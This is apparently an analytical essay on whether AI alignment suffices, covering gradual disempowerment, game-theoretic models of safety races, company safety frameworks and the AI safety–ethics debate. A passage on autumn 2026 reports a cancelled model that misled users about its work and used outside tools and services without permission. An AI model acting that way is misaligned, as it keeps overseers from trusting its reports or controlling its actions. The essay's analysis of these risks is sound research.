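Critics on internet forums asked why people wouldn't ask their AI systems what would happen. They argued that an aligned and capable adviser would tell people if a certain way of running the economy was going to leave them powerless, and people could then choose another. One critic found it very hard to believe that people would solve alignment and then never ask their AI systems about this risk.

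A defender of the argument asked who would be seeking the AI's advice. Leaders who refused to hand power to AI might lose their positions to leaders who were willing. An ordinary citizen might learn from the AI that only a sweeping reform of government would help, and then find that it refused to discuss anything that could destabilise a government.

Suppose ten companies each have a loyal AI adviser. A company that stops having people review its AI's decisions gains 3 units of profit but does 1 unit of damage to each of the ten companies, including itself, so it comes out 2 units ahead whatever the others do. Yet if all ten stop, each gains 3 and loses 10. A good adviser would explain this to its board and add that an agreement to keep the reviews would leave every company 7 units better off than if all ten stopped. That makes an agreement much more likely than if the boards didn't know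 this, but someone still has to check that the companies keep to it.

A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author made a similar point in a comment on Mowshowitz's post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. It compares humanity to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a growing city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them and can see that other humans are pursuing their own growth and security, but the representatives' loyalty may not be enough to save the forest. Mowshowitz's post went further than the paper. He called humanity's gradual loss of power the baseline outcome even if developers align AI to its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

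Other critics expected some people to benefit greatly from AI. One commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought it unlikely that AI companies would create huge wealth without any shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician getting rich from it. This is a good objection to the idea that all of humanity loses control together. But it doesn't support the claim that alignment is enough, because AI that faithfully serves a few very rich people could leave everyone else just as powerless.

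*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. The paper also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. That depends on whether the early steps can be reversed. A company can rehire managers fairly easily, but a population that has lost its economic importance and its ability to strike has much less to bargain with.

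The philosopher Petr Jedlička thought the scenario left out conflict. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objected that Kulveit and colleagues described only feedback that worsens the danger, and none that slows it. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Jedlička expected the mere approach of very advanced AI to cause a "social singularity", an upheaval that could divert or reverse the trend.

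The criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and explained why resistance might fail. It still counts against any suggestion that the slide is inevitable. But it is less reassuring than it may sound, because a violent conflict over AI could also be a catastrophe.

### Who believes that alignment is enough?

Critch returned to the subject in 2024, warning technical researchers that no technical advance in safety or alignment is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. An obedient model can help its user write the code for a dangerous one. Better alignment also lets companies release products sooner, which almost always brings more powerful AI closer. Critch did not oppose such research, and he welcomed some early releases because they helped the public understand what was coming. He wanted researchers to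 think about who would apply their results, but admitted he had no simple rule for them to follow.

One reader replied that work on obedience could still be worthwhile. If AI that disobeys everyone is a much greater danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, then making AI more obedient reduces the total risk on average, even if it sometimes helps the wrong people. So researchers can't use Critch's warning to decide what to work on until they have compared the two dangers.

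Casper took a stronger position in a 2025 essay that described AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge. He wrote that alignment would be enough only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably kind and responsible. He thought both conditions were highly uncertain. Like the 2021 agenda, his essay gave the example of nuclear weapons, which work reliably but are still dangerous because of the institutions that control them.

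Casper's complaint about AI companies was similar to Gebru and Torres's. He thought the emphasis on alignment suited the companies because it could bring them enough wealth and power to rival democratic governments. He wanted the safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation.

An alignment researcher replied in the comments that almost nobody in the field holds the view Casper was attacking. The researcher said that Soares and most other well-known alignment researchers talk about governance and competition all the time, and that the institute where Soares works had largely moved from technical research to policy. The researcher compared alignment to the safety equipment in a high-security biology laboratory. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without this equipment, but that is no reason to stop developing it. The researcher thought some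 people should develop the equipment while others persuade laboratories to use it or argue against the riskiest experiments.

Casper answered that he was judging people by what they worked on, and that many of them acted as if alignment were enough. But people's work is weak evidence of their beliefs, because they can specialize in one problem and still think others need solving. Another commenter, for example, said that he worked on technical safety because he was good at it but gave almost all of his donations to governance.

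The reply refutes the claim that the two camps disagree about whether alignment is sufficient. A more interesting disagreement came later in the exchange, when Casper wrote that existing alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough. The alignment researcher strongly disagreed because he expected future AI to differ from current AI in ways that would make it much harder to align. By late 2026 the evidence was mostly against Casper, since METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even in current models and the UK AI Security Institute considered the problem unsolved.

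They also disagreed about the side effects of alignment research. Casper thought progress on alignment could make misuse more harmful and bring dangerous AI sooner. That is a reason to be selective about alignment research, but it doesn't show that the research is unnecessary.

A third commenter doubted that the challenge was never-ending. He expected a critical period of a few decades at most, after which systems much more capable than people would change the institutions and make most of today's coordination problems obsolete. Casper suspected that the commenter was assuming ordinary institutions would lose control. If the commenter is right, present-day institutions matter mainly for how well they manage the handover, and good alignment matters enormously because people may not get another chance to correct the result.

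### Resilience without superintelligence

One can argue for wider defences without expecting AI to surpass people at everything. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that takes AI seriously as a transformative technology but expects human and organisational change to limit the speed of its effects. They favoured many kinds of defence against AI's risks, "of which alignment is only one part", and considered resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

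They disagreed both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society and with people who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI. They attributed the first belief to many heads of AI companies and also to some of the industry's fiercest critics. They used medicine as an example of a middle way. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they wanted researchers to ask how regulators could test drugs more efficiently.

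Their view makes the production web less likely to arrive quickly. Kapoor and colleagues saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Running a company is also open-ended. But they expected AI to keep improving fast, so the gap gives people more time to prepare but does not protect them permanently.

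Their position is in tension with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Many of the obstacles that slow AI down are people, such as the official who has to approve a drug or the lawyer who has to sign a document. Removing an unnecessary signature can save lives or money. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose their influence through thousands of such removals, each made for a good reason. A reformer would need to know which of these people only cause delay and which keep an institution answerable to the public.

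### What would settle the question

The evidence on both sides is mostly stories, historical comparisons and simple calculations. Kulveit and colleagues proposed collecting better evidence, for instance on AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and the complexity of legislation.

These figures would show how much human involvement had declined, but not whether Critch or Christiano was right. A firm with an automated chief executive would count as part of the decline even if it gave its shareholders exactly what they wanted. It would be more useful to find a case where every AI system did what its operator wanted, but the result was one that all the operators had wanted to avoid.

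Researchers could look for such cases in a simulated market. They would give each AI agent a human owner with known wishes, and check separately that the agent served that owner well when it had no competitors. They would then increase the competition and see whether the owners ended up worse off by their own standards. In some trials the agents could warn their owners, and in others the owners could also make binding agreements. The results would favor Christiano and Shulman's view if warnings alone prevented most of the damage, and Critch's if only binding agreements helped. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) lists failures in the interaction between agents separately from failures in how people govern them, and an experiment would need to make the same distinction.

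A simulation cannot show how real boards and governments would behave with fortunes or wars at stake. The best evidence on that would come from companies that already let AI make important decisions. Their records could show whether boards reduce human review after a rival does, whether the AI warns them against it, and whether its warnings change their minds.

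## Does competition wear down safety?

A company may know how to make its AI systems safer and still not do it, because the work takes time and its rivals will not wait. In the textbook, Hendrycks described a failure to end AI races through cooperation as "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". If he is right, researchers who study only models leave out the largest risk. This is the second main argument for broadening ML safety, after the argument that safety is a property of whole systems.

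### Two companies and a table

The textbook's argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each spends a year in jail, and if both confess, each spends three. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets eight years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years instead of one. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and they call the result a Nash equilibrium because neither suspect could do better by changing course alone.

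Two AI companies can fall into the same trap. Suppose, with invented figures, that they compete for a market worth 10 units. If they take equal care over safety, they get 5 each. If only one cuts its safety work, it releases its product first and takes 9, leaving 1 for the other. But each company that cuts its safety work creates a risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and each company's expected loss from that risk is 2 units.

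| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gains 2 units by cutting safety, whether B is careful (7 instead of 5) or also cuts safety (1 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both cut safety and end up with 1 unit each, when they would have had 5 each if both had been careful. They know about the risk and may sincerely regret it.

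A promise to be careful doesn't change the payoffs in this table, but a fine of more than 2 units for cutting safety would make care the better choice for both. Hendrycks recommended changes of this kind, such as better regulation of companies. He also considered whether repeating the game could help. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. A program called tit-for-tat often won. It cooperated at first and then copied its partner's previous move.

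Repetition helps only if each player can see what the other did and neither knows which round will be the last, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round. AI companies meet these conditions poorly. Outsiders can't easily see how much safety work a company has skipped, and a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may treat the current round as the last one.

### Evidence from older industries

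The 2021 agenda's example of competitive pressure was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks's textbook adds that Boeing wanted to match its rival Airbus with a more fuel-efficient aircraft as quickly as possible. The company added software to make the aircraft more stable, but tested it inadequately and did not train pilots properly.

The Boeing case is good evidence that competition can wear down safety even in an industry with strict rules and long experience. It fits the payoff table less well, because Boeing's managers were probably not choosing a dominant strategy. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing billions of dollars, so cutting corners was a bad decision for the company too. The managers seem to have misjudged the risk while in a hurry, and better information might have stopped them.

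Hendrycks gave two more examples. Ford, under pressure from foreign manufacturers, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear-end collision. At Bhopal, India, in 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people after the company neglected maintenance and training to save money. The Bhopal case is the weakest of the three, since a plant with falling profits may cut maintenance whether or not it is racing competitors.

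Hendrycks picked all three cases because they were disasters, so they can't show how often competition lowers safety. Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet flying has become far safer over the decades. Passengers notice crashes, courts make airlines pay for them, and regulators can ground aircraft. Competition seems to do the most damage where the company taking a risk does not bear most of the consequences.

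### Who pays for safety?

AI may be such a case, according to David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger (2023) pointed out that safety is expensive, partly because it involves keeping people in charge of decisions. An organisation may spend weeks discussing a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds, so a company that insists on the discussion could fall far behind.

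Krueger also called safety from extinction a common good. Everyone benefits from it, including companies that have contributed nothing, so each company has too little reason to contribute. He imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but the developer's own chance of dying is only one in a million, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres. Krueger said he would like to think he would refuse, but he expected that if many people had this choice, everyone would probably die very quickly.

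Courts can partly correct this for ordinary harms by making a company compensate its victims, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

Better alignment does not necessarily help. A badly aligned system is useless, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work while still being untrustworthy, and the temptation to deploy it grows. Krueger called this stage the "ditch of danger". Further improvement would make the system both useful and safe, but a company under pressure may stop before then because it can already make money.

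### A race with a precipice at the end

The payoff table offers only two choices, but a real company decides how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a race in which every team makes that decision. (Carl Shulman is also the commenter who later told Critch that governments would step in before automation killed everyone.) The model works like this:

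- **Skill:** each of *n* teams has a level of skill, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- **Safety:** each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Winning:** the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
- **Outcome:** the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
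- **Enmity:** a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If the enmity, *e*, is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them thinks about lowering its own by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is better than letting a rival win by *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which equals *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is therefore *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

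*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A small advantage in speed is worth just as much when there are more teams, but each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own lack of precautions.

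Both teams would prefer to slow down together. In the two-team race, each team has a 1/2 chance of winning and, if it wins, a 1/2 chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose complete safety, each team's expected payoff would be 1/2.

Knowledge of other teams usually makes matters worse. Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the next best by *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own at least *Δ* lower. Overtaking would give it a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. It gives up if overtaking offers no more than losing, so the leader can stay in front only with a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*. With full enmity, the leader has to accept an 80% chance of disaster to stay in front if its lead is 0.2, and a 20% chance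 if its lead is 0.8. When *µ* = 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, which is another reason a crowded race is dangerous.

The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 1:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
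| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the danger in every column, and removes it completely for two teams that know neither team's skill. The lower half of the table shows that the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's skill than when each knows only its own. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

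Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The percentages depend on assuming that there is a single race, that the winner takes everything and that teams can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. They are therefore not forecasts, and the direction of each effect is more believable than its size.

The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's skill, so it is not an argument for secrecy in general. Teams that agree to be careful need to know about each other's precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust. But information about precautions often reveals skill too. If an inspector reports that a model needs strong safeguards because it could help to build a weapon, the developer's rivals also learn how capable the model is.

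### Does a reckless winner win anything?

The main objection to the race argument is that the people at the first company to build a dangerous system may die with everyone else. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that this makes the usual comparison with an arms race misleading. In a classic arms race, a country that builds more weapons than its rival is at least safer than if it had built fewer, whereas a company that hurries to build an AI it can't control may gain nothing by coming first.

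In the payoff table, cutting safety was the better choice because a company that caused an accident lost only 2 units. If each company's loss were more than 4 units, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the dilemma would disappear.

The situation is different again if the two risks overlap. An accident can ruin an industry only once, so a second reckless company adds less danger than the first did. Suppose the first company to cut safety costs each company 5 units, and the second adds a further 2:

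| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 4, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

Now A prefers to be careful if B is careful (5 instead of 4), but prefers to cut safety if B does (−2 instead of −4). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. Neither company gains by switching alone when both are careful or when both cut safety.

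A company's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. If A thinks B will cut safety with probability *q*, A expects 5 − 9*q* from being careful and 4 − 6*q* from cutting safety, so being careful is better as long as *q* is below one third. A company that hears every day that its rivals are racing may well put *q* above one third. If it does, it will cut safety too, which confirms its rivals' fears.

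Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could create one. The warning makes sense only if AI companies are not already in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would cut safety however anyone described the situation.

The textbook relies less on the prisoner's dilemma than its opening example suggests. Hendrycks compared a race between AI companies to "Chicken", in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver would rather swerve than crash, so driving straight on is the best choice only if the other swerves. In his model, each company bids the level of risk it will tolerate, and the highest bidder takes the prize unless the catastrophe happens. He reported that two equally well-informed competitors would accept a risk of up to 33%. After three such races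 in a row, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would be only about 30%.

That is a strong answer to the objection that fear of disaster will be enough to keep companies careful, and *Racing to the Precipice* gives a similar one. In its model, a reckless winner gets nothing if disaster follows, but the teams still take large risks because they dislike losing to each other. The objection is strongest when enmity is low and everybody agrees about the danger.

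In practice, people disagree a great deal about the danger, and Hendrycks expected races to favour competitors who underestimate it. If five companies make honest but uncertain estimates of the risk, the most optimistic one has the least reason to wait, and the others then have to respond. A race can start this way even if most of the companies would have preferred to avoid it.

Military competition may be harder to reduce. Hendrycks imagined leaders who estimate that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and that not automating them carries a 99% chance of losing a war. He feared they might choose to automate. He also wrote that a destructive arms race benefits nobody, so it would be rational for all sides to cooperate. These claims are compatible, since a country can sensibly seek an agreement while refusing to disarm alone.

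His later work relies less on agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took rivalry between states as given. They expected a state that tried to dominate others with superintelligence to face sabotage, and they wanted to make that threat stable enough to deter any state from trying. They also wanted the United States to stay competitive. In terms of the tables, this is an attempt to lower the payoff from winning. The strategy may be realistic, but it does not test whether the rivalry is as fixed as they assume. A government that accepts their picture also has one more reason to expect the worst of its rivals.

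### What companies put in writing

Some AI companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

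Anthropic's policy had contained a similar reservation since 2024, and Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted them too.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival's model will already help anyone who asks to make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to help protects few people. The argument is weaker for the risk of losing control of AI, because each additional uncontrolled system is a new danger. And if several companies have clauses like this, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

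In 2026 Anthropic went beyond a reservation and gave up its commitment to slow or stop by itself, the change that Calvin criticised and Amodei defended. That year OpenAI also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals partly with models covered by European law. OpenAI said it would keep using its older framework alongside the new one, including where its practices exceed what the law requires.

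These texts are good evidence that companies expect competition to put pressure on safety, but they do not show that any company has lowered a safeguard because of it. A clause that allows weaker safeguards is also compatible with either game, because a company in a stag hunt would want the freedom to respond to a reckless rival, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want an excuse to weaken its safeguards.

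### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a global slowdown in an essay. He wrote that companies should pace the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that they agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all this happened within nine hours.

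The statements fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because public agreement helps in a stag hunt by lowering each company's estimate of the chance that the others will be reckless. They do not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that profits from cutting safety whatever its rivals do would still like its rivals to slow down. Anthropic's two positions are also consistent with each other in a stag hunt, where a company can be willing to slow down with others but not alone.

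ABC News, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), reported that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it, and within days *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over whether to coordinate at all. OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later the same month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company's pace of releases as "breakneck". This pace does not prove that Altman was insincere, because a company can release many products while slowing the growth of their abilities, but most people would not expect it during a slowdown.

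On 28 September OpenAI took a more costly step and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

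Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a new model the company shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Jain added that OpenAI also wanted development inside the company to be safe, but set an extremely high bar for models it gave to users.

The decision is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a company always releases the more capable model. It is weaker evidence about the danger Krueger described, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers would have blamed the company for the damage. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that posed a small risk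 to everyone else.

The commercial loss was also limited, because OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the cancelled model, in November. That month OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If so, the requirements had some effect, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to wait a year while a rival overtook it.

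In November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that President Trump did not mind guardrails on AI, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. His willingness to accept restraint, like that of the companies, depends on a rival. This shows that fear of China limits what the American government will accept. It does not show how China would respond to an offer of mutual limits, which would help to establish which game the two countries are in.

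The record up to the end of 2026 suggests that competition shaped what companies and governments were willing to promise, though at least one company gave up a release because of its own test results. The race argument is mainly about safety work that companies shorten or skip to keep up with competitors, and nobody outside the companies could see how much of this had happened.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a way to check whether competition wears down safety. If the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, we should expect companies to test their models for less time when a rival is close behind and for longer when they are well ahead. Evaluators with access to company records could compare how long each model was tested before release with how close the nearest rival was at the time. They would have to allow for how dangerous each model was, since a more capable model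 needs more testing regardless of competition, and for improvements in the tests, which can make a shorter period just as thorough.

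## Are AI safety and AI ethics one subject?

A company that shortens its tests of an AI model to keep up with a rival may miss the model's bias against women as easily as its ability to hack. Whether both are safety failures, or the bias is an ethics failure, depends on what people mean by "AI safety". Some critics of the broadening complain that it confuses safety with ethics, while others think the two should always have been treated as one subject.

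### Three definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding of Stanford University and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark make the fullest case for removing the line between AI safety and AI ethics. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm and the method of research make no difference.

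Harding and Kirk-Giannini expected many researchers to accept this definition if asked, but thought the field often used a narrower one. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Their examples include the 2021 agenda's emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so research counts only if it uses that field's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. If the Engineering Conception allowed any method of reducing harm, it would be the same as the Safety Conception.

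The three definitions sort some typical projects like this:

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing hiring software for bias | Yes | No | Yes, if the testers use engineering methods |
| Working out whether very capable AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing a licence for training very large models | Yes | Yes | No |
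| Using AI to create new forms of political representation | No | No | No |

### The case for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose between the definitions using conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what purpose a concept serves and then redesign it to serve that purpose better. They gave the concept of AI safety two purposes, to explain what the field's established research programmes have in common and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

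On the first job, they argue that large and small harms are continuous. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and work on robustness or interpretability has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Some of the catastrophes that Hendrycks and others describe, such as the permanent loss of democracy, are also larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. The Engineering Conception has a different gap: it excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to harm people, although these arguments have been central to the field.

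To compare definitions of AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagined three research communities, each organised around one definition. The first ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. The second follows the Catastrophic Conception and automatically ranks work on present or smaller harms last. The third does the same to work that isn't engineering. The authors concluded that the first community would prevent the most harm. They also noted that two teams could run the same experiment on a current model. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only the team that presented it as preparation for future systems would be doing safety research, which rewards people who already believe in the catastrophic view.

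The point about the two teams is good, but the rest of the argument about the second job is close to true by definition, because a community that ranks projects well by harm prevented will prevent more harm than one that ignores some of the options. The argument needs evidence that a broader definition would make people rank projects well, when they might just as easily share the money equally or follow fashion.

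The conclusion also depends heavily on which purposes the concept of AI safety is meant to serve. Someone who thinks the field exists to prevent catastrophe would say the concept should help to do that, and by that standard the narrow definition looks much better.

### What reducing harm leaves out

Even the broad definition doesn't cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some questions Lazar and Nelson wanted the safety field to ask, those about power and legitimacy, are not naturally questions about harm. If a city's housing model left nobody worse off, residents could still ask who gave the city the right to use it.

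Justice for people whom AI has already harmed is also a separate aim from safety, since compensation comes after the damage. Someone refused a loan may be owed an explanation that lets them challenge the decision, even if it prevents no future mistakes. Work on how AI could help people flourish also falls outside safety, as does much of the research on whether a given outcome is harmful or whether fairness can be measured. Safety research usually has to take answers to those questions for granted.

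Under the Safety Conception, AI safety and AI ethics are two overlapping subjects, because a single project can belong to both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical proposals, which include shared conferences and funding, require only this overlap.

### Where the textbook fits

Hendrycks's book doesn't match any of the three definitions. He places AI safety "within the broader context of safety engineering", which sounds like the Engineering Conception, but the book spends more time on game theory and moral philosophy than on engineering. He concentrates on large new threats, which is close to the Catastrophic Conception, but he also includes a section on fairness. Some chapters go beyond even the Safety Conception. The one on beneficial AI covers theories of happiness and ways of adding up different people's welfare, much of which concerns the good AI should do.

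The book also keeps safety and ethics further apart than its title might suggest. In the introduction, Hendrycks says that the part called "Safety" is about making individual AI systems safer. He then asks how people should direct such systems if they succeed in making them safer, and leaves the answer to "Ethics and Society". The one inconsistency is that the introduction lists bias among the topics of the chapter on single-agent safety, while the section on bias is in the chapter on beneficial AI. This is only weak evidence that the broadening has confused two subjects.

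### Different names for different problems

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making the opposite case. He wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He said that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

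Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk from AI. He advised people to name their exact concern, such as "deepfakes". This goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal because it would also divide the narrow meaning of "safety", which covers problems as different as stolen models and deceptive ones.

Albergotti supported them with a comparison to the American agency for workplace safety, which tries to prevent physical injuries and would probably do that less well if it also had to fight discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. He also feared that a broad meaning of "safety" would drag the subject into partisan politics. The comparison works for staffing, since few people are expert in both bioweapons and image generators. It works less well for causes, because hate speech and bomb instructions can come from the same training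 data, while a crane accident and a manager's prejudice have little in common.

Yudkowsky also guessed that people who work on AI bias were broadening the word to stop work on preventing extinction. He gave no evidence for this, and his guess doesn't fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who would prioritize catastrophic risks if work on them turned out to prevent the most harm.

Alondra Nelson told Semafor that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly, and that the British government had recently tried to narrow the definition. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade the term had been associated with a small group of people worried about catastrophe. Both may be right about different circles, and the oldest definition is not necessarily the most useful.

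Others want to narrow the word in the opposite direction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is named after Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the American car industry (AUC is a measure of how well a classifier performs). Carmakers used to blame accidents on drivers and roads more than on the design of their cars, and the paper sees a similar evasion in the AI industry. It argues that AI safety is about present harms, which fall most heavily on marginalised communities, and should stay focused on those harms. This definition and Yudkowsky's would each exclude much of what the other covers.

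### Can anyone rank the harms?

Ranking projects by merit assumes that people can compare the harms the projects would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one project would stop banks' AI systems from wrongly refusing 20,000 mortgages, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. As in Krueger's example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, so almost everyone would fund the second project first.

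But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. If the true figure is one in a billion, the project prevents eight deaths on average, and the choice depends on whether 2,500 wrongly refused mortgages are as bad as one death. Reasonable people will disagree about that. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will choose the second project in either case.

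So ranking by merit shifts the dispute between the two fields from definitions to probabilities and values. Those are at least the right things to argue about, but the dispute remains. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspected that work on catastrophe would not turn out to have more merit than other work, while Soares would be sure that it did. A committee with both views on it could accept the Safety Conception unanimously and still disagree about which grants to fund.

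Giving AI safety and AI ethics separate names doesn't avoid the need to compare them. A government with one research budget still has to divide it, and even giving half to each field implicitly compares them. Health services already compare deaths with disabilities when they decide which treatments to pay for. Their methods are disputed, but they have far better data on these outcomes than anyone has on extinction.

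### Do separate names hide shared causes?

AI safety and AI ethics don't have to be one subject. Lung cancer and heart disease have different names and different specialists, even though smoking causes both. Separate names do little harm if the specialists talk to each other.

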